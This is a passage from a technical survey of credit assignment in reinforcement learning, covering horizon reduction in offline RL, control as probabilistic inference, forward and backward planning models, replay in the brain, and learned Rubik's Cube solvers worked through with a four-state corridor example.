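The main experiments used offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner trains on a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment, so the forward part was over before learning began. In simulation, scripted controllers had moved cubes, pressed buttons or walked through a maze at random, and the learner had to use these recordings to reach goals that the scripts had not been given.

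Park and colleagues chose four hard tasks: rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm, solving 20-button and 24-button versions of the puzzle Lights Out, and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. They increased the data from 1 million recorded steps to 1 billion. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four scored zero on the cubes. Making the networks up to 35 times larger, at 591 million parameters, did not fix this. With two cubes or 16 buttons, the standard methods generally improved as the data grew, so the recordings were probably not the problem.

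They then shortened the horizon in several ways. The table gives average success rates at the end of training. The cubes and puzzles used 1 billion recorded steps, and the maze used 100 million.

| Task | One-step backups | n-step backups | Imitation with subgoals | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| 20-button puzzle | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| 24-button puzzle | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
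| Humanoid maze | 36% | 91% | 27% | 53% |

The algorithms in the first two columns differ only in n, which was 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. The gap between their results is the best evidence that long chains of backups limited the learner's performance in the puzzles and the maze.

On the cubes, however, n-step backups also scored zero. The best result came from a method that learns no values. It imitates the recordings with two networks, one that proposes a state to reach n steps later and one that picks actions to get there. Park and colleagues explain this by a second kind of horizon. Even with perfect values, a single network has to learn which small movement now helps reach a goal thousands of steps away, and a nearby subgoal makes that easier.

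SHARSA, the paper's own method, combines the two remedies by using n-step values to choose among 32 proposed subgoals. It was the only approach to make real progress on all four tasks, but its score on the cubes fell from 36% with 100 million recorded steps to 21% with 1 billion.

### Joining two halves of a route

An n-step return makes the chain n times shorter, but its length still grows in proportion to the task. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, tried to make it grow far more slowly by learning values for pairs of states. V(s, g) is γ raised to the number of steps on the shortest route from s to a goal g. Since a route through some midpoint w can never be shorter than the shortest route, V(s, g) is at least V(s, w) × V(w, g). This gives the update

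V(s, g) ← max over w of [ V(s, w) × V(w, g) ]

In the corridor, each pair of neighbours starts with a value of 0.9. One round of updates gives 0.81 for A to C and for C to the exit. The next round multiplies these to get 0.656 for A to the exit. This is 0.9⁴ instead of the earlier 0.9³ because this definition also discounts the last step. Each round can double the distance covered, so a route of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds, while one-step backups would need about a thousand. The learner joins short stretches from anywhere along the route instead of passing value back from the goal one state at a time.

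When a neural network estimates the values, taking the maximum over midpoints tends to pick the ones it has overestimated most. Earlier methods of this kind rarely worked beyond simple two-dimensional problems. Transitive RL considers only midpoints that lie between s and g in the same recording, replaces the strict maximum with a softer one, and gives more weight to short stretches because the estimates for long ones depend on them.

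With 1 billion recorded steps, the success rates were:

- 20-button puzzle: 97% for transitive RL, 47% for Monte Carlo and 19% for one-step TD
- 24-button puzzle: 51%, 37% and 13%
- humanoid maze: 79%, 79% and 3%

Transitive RL also matched the best n-step version for each task without anyone having to choose n. A likely reason it beat Monte Carlo in the puzzles is that the scripts pressed buttons at random, so the recorded route between two positions was often much longer than necessary. Monte Carlo learning takes its distances directly from those recordings.

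Transitive RL has a smaller advantage over other ways of shortening the horizon. Park and colleagues' scores for the standard methods match those in the horizon-reduction study after 1 million training steps. At that point, a variant of SHARSA that also ranks individual actions had reached 96% and 59% on the two puzzles, and n-step backups had reached 82% in the maze. Transitive RL is a single, simpler method that came close to the best specialist method on two of the three tasks. It assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that the task is to reach a goal. Extending it to random outcomes or general rewards is an open problem.

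Shortening the horizon can also cause errors, because a good step can get a low value if a bad one follows it. Suppose a recording shows the corridor agent stepping from B to C and then back to B. The two-step target for the first move is 0.9² × 0.81, or about 0.66, although stepping to C and carrying on is worth 0.81. Park and colleagues acknowledge that n-step methods assume the recordings are close to optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the best policy. It describes three ways this can happen but leaves open which tasks and datasets are safe.

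### Forward and backward messages

The same two directions appear in probabilistic inference, which calculates how likely different explanations or outcomes are. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) treats a discount factor of 0.9 as a 10% chance that the process ends at each step. Suppose each move between rooms in the corridor carries that risk, but the final step through the exit is safe. Suppose also that B has a second door, which leads to a side room with no way out, and that a walker at B tosses a coin to choose a door.

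The forward message for a state is the probability that the walker reaches it from A. It is 1 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 for C and 0.9 × 0.405 = 0.3645 for D. The backward message for a state is the probability that the walker reaches the exit from there. Its calculation starts at the other end, with 1 for D, 0.9 for C and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 for B.

| State | Forward message | Backward message | Product |
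|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.365 |
| C | 0.405 | 0.9 | 0.365 |
| D | 0.365 | 1 | 0.365 |
| Side room | 0.405 | 0 | 0 |

The product is the probability that a walk passes through the state and ends at the exit. Dividing it by 0.365, the chance of reaching the exit, gives 1 for each corridor state and 0 for the side room. A walker who reaches the exit must therefore have passed through all four corridor states, so each is a bottleneck.

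Boutilier and colleagues describe the forward calculation as multiplying the starting probabilities by a table of transition probabilities, once per step. They also note that a later state can be evidence about an earlier one but cannot affect it. The walker's escape proves that the coin favoured C, but did not cause it to.

The agent needs only the backward messages to choose an action, because how it reached its current state no longer matters. At B, the door to C leads to the exit with probability 0.81, and the other door never does. Both passes require a model of the environment but no training, so a planner could run them at inference before its first move.

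### When the log of a message is a value

Without the side room, the backward messages are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. These equal the values from TD learning because the only reward is 1 at the exit, so the expected reward is the probability of reaching the exit. For tasks with rewards at every step, Levine introduces an imaginary yes-or-no event, "this step was optimal", with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward and is at most zero. The backward message β(s, a) is then the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal, given that the agent takes action a in state s.

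Probabilities multiply, whereas rewards add, and taking logs turns one into the other. When an action has a certain outcome s′,

log β(s, a) = r(s, a) + log β(s′)

This is the undiscounted Bellman backup, with the log of the message in place of the value. In the corridor, a penalty of 0.105 per move can replace the 10% risk, because exp(−0.105) is 0.9. The message for taking the door from B to C is still 0.81, and its log is −0.21, the negative of the total penalty for the two moves from B to D.

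The one remaining difference is that the Bellman equation takes the value of the best action, while the message for a state adds up the messages for all its actions. If two actions have log messages of −2 and −5, the result (leaving out a constant for the number of actions) is log(e⁻² + e⁻⁵) = −1.95, slightly above the maximum of −2. The resulting policy takes the better action about 95% of the time. Levine shows that this policy maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its choices, an approach called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. As the rewards grow larger relative to the bonus, the policy approaches the one that maximises reward alone.

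Levine traces the link between estimation and control to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how an algorithm for smoothing noisy estimates could also solve certain control problems.

### Where the equivalence needs care

The messages match the Bellman backup only when actions have deterministic effects. When the next state is random, the message is the log of the average of exp(V(s′)), and one very good outcome can dominate that average. Suppose a safe door leads to a total reward of −2, and a risky door leads to 0 or −10 with equal probability. The risky door is worse on average, at −5, but its log message is log(0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰), or about −0.69, which is higher than the safe door's −2. A policy built from these messages would choose the risky door 79% of the time.

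The calculation goes wrong because it assumes success and infers what probably happened. If everything went well, the risky door probably led to its good outcome, but an agent at the door cannot arrange that. Levine notes that the method in effect lets the agent influence the environment's dynamics as well as its own actions. The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and let only the policy vary. The backup then uses the ordinary average of the next state's value, and the agent chooses the risky door about 5% of the time. This version is still a form of approximate probabilistic inference, but the simple backward pass no longer gives the right answer by itself.

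The problem doesn't arise when the whole task is to reach one goal and the agent takes the action with the highest chance of success, because the log of a probability ranks actions in the same order as the probability itself.

This also assumes that the agent knows the environment's probabilities, but a reinforcement learner usually has to discover them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents K-learning as a modification of Levine's framework that deals with the statistical problem of learning an unknown system. The paper also relates K-learning to Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one plausible version of the environment at random and acts as if it were true.

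## Agents that learn from imagined steps, forward or backward

After its first reward in the four-state corridor, the one-step TD learner had to walk the corridor three more times before its estimate for A was right, although it saw nothing new on those walks. Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, lets an agent make the same updates without the extra walks. The agent learns a model of its environment from real steps, uses the model to imagine more steps, and updates its values from both.

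*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces today's learned "world models" to Sutton's paper and to one Jürgen Schmidhuber published the same year. Schmidhuber modelled the environment with a recurrent neural network, so that a program could assign credit by passing gradients back through the model.

### One round of Dyna

The original algorithm, Dyna-Q, repeats three operations:

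1. The agent takes a real step and makes a TD update from it.
2. It adds the step to its model.
3. It picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, gets the reward and next state from the model, and makes the same kind of update. It does this N times before the next real step.

Dyna-Q stores a value for each action in each state, and its targets use the value of the best action in the next state. The corridor has only one action per state, so one value per state is enough there.

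After the first walk, D's estimate is 1 and the others are 0. If the agent now picks states at random, no estimate changes until it picks C, whose estimate rises to 0.9. It then has to pick B, and after that A. With four states to choose from, picking the right one takes four tries on average each time, so A's estimate is correct after about 12 imagined steps and no further walking.

Experience replay, which stores real steps and reuses them, may make a model unnecessary. If a model reproduces every recorded step perfectly and the agent imagines steps only from states it has visited, the updates are identical to those from replay, as van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) point out in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* On Atari video games, their replay-based program outscored an earlier agent that learned from a model, with less experience and computation. A model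 has a clearer advantage when the agent needs steps it has no record of, such as several possible futures from a state it has just entered for the first time.

### Two kinds of imagined step

Dyna-Q uses a forward model. It starts from a remembered state s, imagines a reward r̂ and a next state ŝ′, and updates the remembered state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r̂ + γ V(ŝ′) − V(s) ]

With a backward model, the agent starts from s and imagines a state s̃ that could have come just before it. It then updates the imagined state:

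V(s̃) ← V(s̃) + α [ r̂ + γ V(s) − V(s̃) ]

Forward and backward imagined steps both pass value from the later state to the earlier one. In a forward step, the agent starts from the earlier state and imagines the later one, while a backward step does the reverse. In the corridor, an agent that steps back from D imagines C, then B, then A, and needs three updates, compared with about 12 for random forward steps.

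A backward model is harder to learn because it depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the environment. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, give the relation as

P(s̃, a | s) = P(s | s̃, a) × π(a | s̃) × d(s̃) / d(s)

π(a | s̃) is the probability that the policy takes action a in s̃, and d is the share of time the agent spends in a state. Only the first factor on the right is a property of the environment. Suppose the agent reaches B from A on three walks out of four and from the second entrance, Z, on the fourth. The model will learn that A precedes B with probability 75%. If the agent later comes to prefer Z, that figure will be wrong, although the corridor has not changed. The people in Sharp and Eldar's experiments had a similar bias towards whatever was common during learning. Giving the model the agent's action as an input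 does not remove the dependence on the agent's behaviour.

### Prioritized sweeping

Dyna wastes most of its imagined steps because it picks them at random. Prioritized sweeping, published in 1993 by Moore and Atkeson and independently by Peng and Williams, works backward from states whose values have just changed. The agent keeps a queue of possible updates, ordered by how much each would change a value estimate. It makes the largest update, then queues updates for the states that lead to the one it just updated.

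Suppose the reward at the exit rises from 1 to 2 after the agent has learned the corridor. D's estimate goes up by 1, which puts C in the queue with an expected change of 0.9. Updating C adds B, at 0.81, and updating B adds A and Z, each at 0.729. The dead-end side room never enters the queue, because no route from it leads to the exit.

The sweep stops when the remaining changes fall below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the default in Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, a change of 1 with γ = 0.9 spreads back 43 steps. The sweep starts wherever the agent has just learned something, whereas HSPr always starts from the goal.

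### Fan-in and fan-out

Chelu and colleagues asked which kinds of environment favour each direction. Their first experiments used random chains, in which states form layers and every step leads to the next layer. They drew the transition probabilities at random and put rewards on the steps into the last layer. The agent estimated values but did not have to choose actions.

A state's fan-in is the number of states that lead into it, and its fan-out is the number it can lead to. In the "channelling" chain, 500 states led to 50, which led to 5. The "broadcasting" chain reversed this order, from 5 to 50 to 500.

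Backward planning gave more accurate values than forward planning in the channelling chain, but less accurate ones in the broadcasting chain. Across a series of two-layer chains, from 500 states leading to 5 through to 5 leading to 500, the advantage shifted from backward to forward planning, whether the models were true or learned.

A backward model works better with large fan-in, because one discovery can correct many earlier states at once, and worse with large fan-out, because each correction uses only one of the possible next states. If a crossroads leads to ten equally likely streets, one worth 10 and the others worth 0, the crossroads is worth 1, ignoring discounting. A backward step from the good street moves the crossroads' estimated value towards 10, and only backward steps from the other streets bring it down again. Forward planning, as Chelu and colleagues set it up, averages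 over all ten streets in a single update.

Sharp and Eldar found the opposite in people, who predicted backward when future events outnumbered present ones. But their participants were choosing actions, which takes less effort when there are few predecessors to consider. A learner revising its values benefits more from a backward step when there are many predecessors to revise.

Chelu and colleagues next used a maze of 48 states in which the agent had to reach a goal. The best state to plan from depended on what the agent had already updated. After a real step from s to s′, ordinary learning has changed the value of s. Planning backward therefore worked better from s, because it carried that change to earlier states, while planning forward worked better from s′, where the agent was about to act. When the researchers switched off ordinary learning, so that all updates came from planning, backward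 planning worked better from s′ and forward planning from s.

They also made the maze unpredictable. In one version, half of all moves went to a random neighbouring cell. In two others, the goal gave a reward only 50% or 10% of the time. Random moves caused errors in the learned models, and these errors harmed backward planning less than forward planning. Backward planning also found a good policy faster when the reward was random, although at 10% even the backward model became too inaccurate.

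Van Hasselt and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a grid of four connected rooms. The backward agent learned faster than the forward one, both with reliable moves and when 20% of moves went wrong. With reliable moves, the forward agent eventually caught up and the backward agent ended slightly behind. The researchers suspect this was because the backward agent's model still partly reflected how the agent had behaved in the early episodes. With unreliable moves, the forward agent never reached the best policy, but planning forward may not have been the cause. Its model drew the next state and the reward independently, so it could produce combinations that never occur.

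### When the model is wrong

Van Hasselt and colleagues give a general reason why errors might do less harm in a backward model than in a forward one. A faulty backward model leads the agent to update the value of an imaginary state from a real one, which seems harmless because the imaginary state never occurs. A faulty forward model leads it to update the value of a real state from an imaginary one.

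Suppose the corridor agent has learned the correct values, but its model treats a space behind the wall as a state next to B. The agent can never go there, so that space still has its starting estimate, say 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one forward step from B to that space raises B's estimate from 0.81 to 1.18, and repeating the step moves it towards 4.5. A backward step from B treats the space as a state that leads to B, so it lowers the space's estimate from 5 to 4.57 and leaves B's unchanged.

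The protection fails if the agent takes another step back, say from the wall to A, because a real state again takes its value from an imaginary one. The target for A is then 0.9 × 4.57, or about 4.1, when the correct value is 0.729.

Aminmansour and colleagues avoid this with multi-step backups. Each update uses the imagined rewards along the way and the value of the real state where the chain began, however far back the agent imagines. In the example, A's target becomes 0.9² × 0.81, or about 0.66, which is close to correct.

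They tested this in BorderWorld, a 42 × 42 grid with a reward in the centre and a border the agent cannot enter. They gave the agent a model that was perfect except that it allowed steps into the border, and they set all starting values high. Forward planning failed with both one-step and multi-step updates, because the agent kept heading for the border. Backward planning with repeated one-step updates failed too. Multi-step backward planning worked, as did a version that took a single step back from each real state and then stopped. Backward planning therefore worked only when the agent also avoided updating real states from imaginary ones.

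BorderWorld contains the flaw by design, so Aminmansour and colleagues also tried three standard tasks with neural-network models learned from data. In Puddleworld, a navigation task, and Catcher, a simple video game, multi-step backward planning did best. The two forward methods and the repeated one-step backward method did worse than Q-learning without a model, so their imagined steps hurt performance. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, most of the methods beat Q-learning. When the models kept learning during the task, the overall pattern held, but the forward methods improved more and some of the backward ones became much worse.

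Two objections remain, both from the NeurIPS reviews of *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020). One reviewer asked what guarantees that a backward model's mistakes fall on unreachable states. If the corridor agent wrongly imagines that the side room leads to D, it assigns a value of 0.9 to a real room with no way out.

The other reviewer doubted that updates to fictional states are harmless in a powerful neural network. Such networks tend to represent unfamiliar inputs much like familiar ones, so changing the value of a fictional state could change the values of real ones. Aminmansour and colleagues expect that a network with enough capacity can fit the fictional state without changing the values of real states. Their experiments only partly test this. On the three standard tasks, the values of different states shared weights, but the agent computed them from the frozen features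 of a small network with 200 hidden units. It is still unknown whether a large network that is learning its own features would behave as they expect.

### Stepping back from a goal the agent has never reached

The agents described so far imagined steps back from states they had visited, so they had nothing useful to pass back until they first found a reward. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (Edwards, Downs and Davidson, 2018) removed this delay by telling the agent what the goal was. While the agent explored forward from the start state, a second process imagined short sequences of steps backward from the goal and added them to the stored experience the agent learned from.

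Their backward model was a neural network that predicted how the state had changed in the last step. It learned from experience near the start but made predictions near the goal, so at first it imagined steps through walls the agent had not yet encountered. Edwards and colleagues argue that these imagined steps can still help, because they draw the agent towards the goal until the agent finds the wall and the model adjusts. HSPr also encountered impossible states when it searched back from a goal, but it had no later experience to correct them.

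In grids from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20, the agent learned faster than DDQN, a standard method without imagined steps, and its lead grew with grid size. It also had an advantage in the Towers of Hanoi, but its performance deteriorated with three discs, possibly from overfitting. These problems are very small; the three-disc puzzle has only 27 legal arrangements.

### Backward models in 2025 and 2026

Backward planning is much less popular than forward planning in modern agents that use models, according to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Three papers from 2026 use a process that runs backward, but none uses it to imagine earlier states and pass value to them.

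In *Two Actions from One State* (2026), the backward part helps the agent represent what it sees. An encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and a forward model predicts the next list. This training alone can let two different pasts lead to the same list, which loses information, so the paper adds a "lookback" network trained to reconstruct the previous list from the next one and the action. If the network's error stays below ε and its output changes at most ℓ times as fast as its input, then two previous lists a distance x apart must lead to next lists at least (x − 2ε)/ℓ apart. For example, if x = 1, ε = 0.1 and ℓ = 2, the next lists must be at least 0.4 apart.

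*Σ-LeWM* (2026) similarly trains a world model for robot control with a backward model and a model that infers the action connecting two states. These two models only provide extra training objectives, and the system keeps only the forward model at inference. This fits the formula "backward in training, forward at inference", although the backward model predicts the past rather than assigning credit for a reward.

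*SkillFlow* (2026) is closer to credit assignment. It compares the probability an agent's policy assigned to an action beforehand with the probability a second, "backward" policy assigns to it given the result. If the first is 0.6 and the second 0.1, the action looked good but turned out badly. The backward policy scores steps the agent took, so it doesn't need to generate imagined predecessors.

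### Replay in the brain

Chelu and colleagues note that planning in the brain may also involve a forward and a backward process. The evidence comes mainly from place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. When the rat pauses in a maze, the cells often fire again in a rapid sequence that traces a path through it. Some of these replays run in the order of travel and others in reverse.

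Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that a single rule produces both. They treated each replayed step as a Dyna-style update and assumed that the brain makes the most useful update first, where

priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect because the update improves its choice in that state. Need is the expected number of future visits to the state, with later visits discounted. Suppose the corridor agent is at A and still tosses a coin at B to choose between the door to C, worth 0.81, and the door to the side room, worth 0. Learning to choose C raises its expected reward at B from 0.405 to 0.81, a gain of 0.405. B is one step ahead, so if the agent expects to visit it only once, the need is 0.9 and the priority is about 0.36. If the agent will never visit B again, the priority is 0.

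Prioritized sweeping ranks updates only by how much they would change a value. Gain counts a change only if it affects a choice, and need measures how likely the animal is to visit a place. When a rat has just found an unexpected reward, gain is highest for the step that led to it, then for the step before that, so replay runs in reverse. When the rat is about to set off, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay runs forward.

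Some findings fit this account well. Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster had reported in 2016 that backward replay became more frequent when a reward increased and less frequent when it decreased, while forward replay did not change. In 2021, Yunzhe Liu, Mattar, Daw and colleagues recorded magnetic signals from people's brains and found backward replay after a reward. This replay was stronger for experiences that would be more useful for later choices.

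Other results are harder to reconcile with this account, especially the idea that forward replay plans the next move. Gillespie and colleagues found in 2021 that the places rats replayed before a choice did not predict where they went. The rats tended to replay places where they had found rewards earlier and places they had not visited recently, which suggests that replay helps to preserve memories. Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer reported in 2019 that when rats deprived of either food or water chose between the two, the rats more often replayed the path to the option they did not prefer. A need term based on where the rat is about to go would predict the reverse.

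### Does a model remove the delay?

In *tailcalled's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the user tailcalled observed that an agent that discovers a shortcut has to pass its value back one state at a time, which is slow. Another commenter replied that this is a weakness of learning without a model. An agent with a good model, the commenter said, could work out the shortcut's consequences immediately, without taking more real steps, and use it in the same episode.

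tailcalled answered that the problem reappears inside the model. DreamerV3, an agent that learns from imagined experience, still trains a value function by chaining estimates back. The commenter agreed that it may be the same problem but considered it far easier there, because a program can search a tree of imagined moves or pass gradients through the model. They then disagreed about how far this goes. DreamerV3 imagines only 16 steps at a time, and tailcalled argued that longer rollouts cost more and become chaotic. For the commenter, the comparison that mattered was with running a real robot for 16 steps. tailcalled's last point was that DreamerV3 relies on its value function to stand in for everything after step 16, since imagining that far ahead would take too much computation.

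On the narrow question, tailcalled is right. In the corridor, Dyna cuts the number of real walks from four to one, but value still needs three backups to get from D to A. The commenter is right that imagined backups usually take far fewer resources than real steps, which is the reason for using Dyna. But an agent cannot simply skip the chain of backups. In Puddleworld, the version of Aminmansour and colleagues' agent that imagined only one step back from each real state did worse than Q-learning without a model, probably because value spread too slowly.

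## The Rubik's Cube: training outward from the solved state, searching towards it

An agent learning to solve a Rubik's Cube by trial and error would almost never find a reward to pass back to earlier moves. Only one of the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states is solved. A program that turned the faces at random would reach it about once in that many moves, or once in 1,400 years at a billion moves a second.

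Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search*, avoided the wait by starting from the solved cube. Their program, DeepCubeA, makes each training state by scrambling a solved cube with between 1 and 30 random quarter turns, and learns from these states without human solutions.

### How correct estimates spread

A neural network takes in the colours of the cube's 54 stickers and outputs J(s), an estimate of the number of moves from state s to the solved cube. The program fixes the estimate for the solved cube at 0. For every other training state, it tries all 12 quarter turns and trains the network towards the target

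J′(s) = min over a of [ 1 + J(A(s, a)) ]

where A(s, a) is the state that follows move a. This is the Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards and no discounting.

In this example, someone turns the right face of a solved cube, then the top face. All estimates start at 0, and a program with unlimited memory updates every state in each round.

| After round | Solved | Right face turned | Right, then top turned | Any cube three moves away |
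|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first round, every unsolved cube gets an estimate of 1 + 0 = 1, which is correct only for cubes one move from solved. In the second round, all 12 neighbours of a cube two moves from solved have an estimate of 1, so its estimate rises to 2. A cube one move from solved stays at 1 because the solved cube is its neighbour. After n rounds, the estimates are correct for every cube within n moves of solved.

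DeepCubeA cannot store an estimate for every state, so it relies on the network to generalise from 10 billion training examples. It calculates the targets with a second, frozen copy of the network, and replaces that copy only when the training error falls below a threshold. When Agostinelli and colleagues replaced it at every step, training sometimes became unstable. They describe the training procedure as a simplified form of prioritized sweeping, and the network did learn to solve lightly scrambled cubes first.

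They also tried giving the network better targets. Looking two moves ahead made training take five times longer and brought no clear gain. Training on true distances from an exact solver gave better estimates for cubes scrambled with 20 or more moves, but a simple greedy search then did worse on cubes scrambled with fewer.

### Searching from the scrambled cube

At inference, DeepCubeA searches forward from the scrambled cube with weighted A*, which gives each state the score

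f = λg + h

Here g is the number of moves made so far, h is the network's estimate of the number left, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. For the cube, λ was 0.6. A state ten moves into the search with an estimated nine left scores 15, while a state four moves in with an estimated 13 left scores 15.4. The program explores the first one sooner, although the second one's estimated solution is shorter (17 moves against 19). A weight below 1 usually makes the search faster and the solutions longer. To use its graphics processors (GPUs) efficiently, the program expands the 10,000 lowest-scoring states at once.

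DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes, each scrambled with at least 1,000 random moves. It found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. Another 36.4% of its solutions were two moves longer than the shortest, and the remaining 3.3% were four moves longer. On average, it generated 6.62 million states and took 24 seconds per cube. Its predecessor, in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018), used Monte Carlo tree search and took a median of 10 minutes.

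An exact solver built on knowledge of the cube's mathematics was even faster on these cubes, at 2.2 seconds, but it needed 182 GB of lookup tables, compared with 0.06 GB for DeepCubeA's network. On three cubes at the maximum distance of 26 moves, the exact solver took nearly four hours on average, while DeepCubeA found shortest solutions in 19 seconds.

Ordinary A* guarantees a shortest solution only if the heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. DeepCubeA's network overestimated it for about a third of 100,000 sample cubes, though by more than one move for only 2.6%. The weighting can also make solutions longer, as *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) points out.

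### Learning from the scrambles alone

Later programs kept the outward scrambles but dropped the backups. *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (Takano, 2021) trained a network to predict the last scrambling move from the scrambled cube. To solve a cube, the program undoes the predicted move, then predicts again.

This works because a particular short scramble is more likely than a particular long one. If all 12 turns are equally likely, a particular two-turn scramble has a chance of 1 in 144, and a particular four-turn scramble has a chance of 1 in 20,736. The most likely last move therefore tends to belong to a short route, but many long routes to the same state can together be more likely than a short one. To guard against this, Takano's program uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates at each depth, and ranks whole paths by the product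 of their moves' probabilities.

Takano's network trained on about 52 billion examples, compared with DeepCubeA's 10 billion. Takano reports using less training data than DeepCubeA, but that figure counts 2 billion scrambles, each of which supplied 26 examples, one per move.

Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, trained a network to predict how many random moves had produced each cube. The number of moves is only a rough guide to distance. Three anticlockwise turns of one face give the same cube as one clockwise turn, so the same state can appear in training with the label 3 or the label 1. The network learns roughly the average label for each state. Beam search can still use these predictions, since it only has to pick out the cubes that are likely to be nearer the goal.

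The table compares results on DeepCubeA's 1,000 test cubes, where the shortest solutions average 20.64 moves.

| Solver | States kept at each depth | Average moves | Shortest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCubeA, 2019 | (uses weighted A*) | 21.50 | 60.3% |
| DeepCubeA, later update | (uses weighted A*) | 21.35 | 65.0% |
| Takano | 262,144 | 21.26 | 69.6% |
| Chervov and colleagues, ten layers | 262,144 | 21.14 | 75.4% |
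| Chervov and colleagues, one layer | 16.8 million | 20.83 | 90.4% |
| Chervov and colleagues, ten layers | 16.8 million | 20.69 | 97.3% |
| Chervov and colleagues, best of 26 networks | 16.8 million each | 20.67 | 98.4% |

Most of the improvement came from searching more widely at inference. A one-layer network with the wide beam did much better than a ten-layer network with the narrow one. More training data stopped helping at around 8 billion examples, whereas wider beams kept shortening the solutions.

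Even the 26 networks failed to find a shortest solution for sixteen of the test cubes, though they did solve all sixteen. Distance from the goal may not be the reason, since DeepCubeA had found shortest solutions for the three cubes at the maximum distance. Chervov and colleagues published the sixteen as a separate test set.

### Larger cubes and other puzzles

The same method produced the first learned solvers for larger cubes. On the 4×4×4 cube, which has about 10⁴⁵ states, Chervov and colleagues' solutions averaged 46.5 moves, compared with 53.5 for the best entries from more than a thousand teams in a 2023 Kaggle programming contest. On the 5×5×5 cube, their solutions averaged 92.2 moves, compared with 96.6, but this took 69 separately trained networks. The new solutions were shorter for every cube in the contest. The published version, *A machine learning approach that beats Rubik's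 cubes*, adds that a single network can solve a broad range of puzzles with up to 10¹⁴⁵ states.

*Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to scramble the cube and another to solve it. The scrambling policy starts from the solved cube and is trained to reach every state equally often. The solving policy starts from a scrambled cube and is trained to return it to the solved state. Training pushes the two policies towards matching probabilities for each route, and a penalty discourages long routes. Morozov and colleagues prove that if the average route is as short as possible, both policies follow only shortest paths. They call the solving policy "backward", although planning researchers would call it forward because it moves from the present state towards the goal.

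In practice the learned policies are imperfect, so they still need a beam search, but a much smaller one. On the 4×4×4 cube, Morozov and colleagues' program solved every test with a beam of 4,096 states, while Chervov and colleagues' method needed 262,144. With a beam of about 2 million, Morozov and colleagues' program took 51 seconds per cube instead of 331, though its solutions were slightly longer (53.9 moves against 53.5). It is faster mainly because its network scores all the moves from a state at once, whereas Chervov and colleagues' method runs the network separately on each neighbouring state.

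Litvak (2026), in *One Global Beam Across Many GPUs*, made the search larger by spreading one beam over eight GPUs. At the eighth step of a search on the 4×4×4 cube, the beam held 2.9 billion states, about 170 times as many as Chervov and colleagues' widest beam. Litvak does not report a complete solution from that run.

For very large cubes, hand-designed methods can do without this kind of search. *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of 2.37+o(1) of Optimal* (Mrzyglocki, Rokicki and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed sequences of turns that move a few pieces and leave the rest in place, applying each sequence to many parts of the cube at once. As cubes grow, the number of moves it needs approaches at most 2.37 times a lower bound that holds for almost every scramble of a cube that size. The program beats earlier solvers on cubes with about 840 or more squares per side.

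### What outward training assumes

All the learned solvers start from a known, complete goal state. With a partial goal, as in the blocks problem, a person or program would first have to choose complete states that satisfy it. Unlike HSPr's backward steps, scrambles never produce an impossible state, because they consist of legal turns.

The second assumption is that the moves can be undone. This is easy on the cube, because the opposite turn reverses any turn. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there, so a program that pushed boxes from the solved position would create states with no way back. Agostinelli and colleagues instead generated training states by pulling boxes, the exact reverse of pushing them. DeepCubeA then solved all 1,000 of its Sokoban tests. The method worked because they could write down the reverse rule.

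Takano advises training on scrambles at least as long as the hardest test problem requires, since otherwise the network would not generalise to harder states. Morozov and colleagues' results suggest that this is not always necessary. They trained on 4×4×4 scrambles of at most 30 moves, yet their program solved cubes in an average of more than 50 moves. Those solutions were probably not the shortest, so the result shows that the policy can solve cubes from unfamiliar states, but not that it does so efficiently.

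### Moving the starting point back

A learner can also work outward from the goal without a reverse model. In a reverse curriculum, it practises first from states near the goal and then from states further away, though each attempt still runs forward in time.

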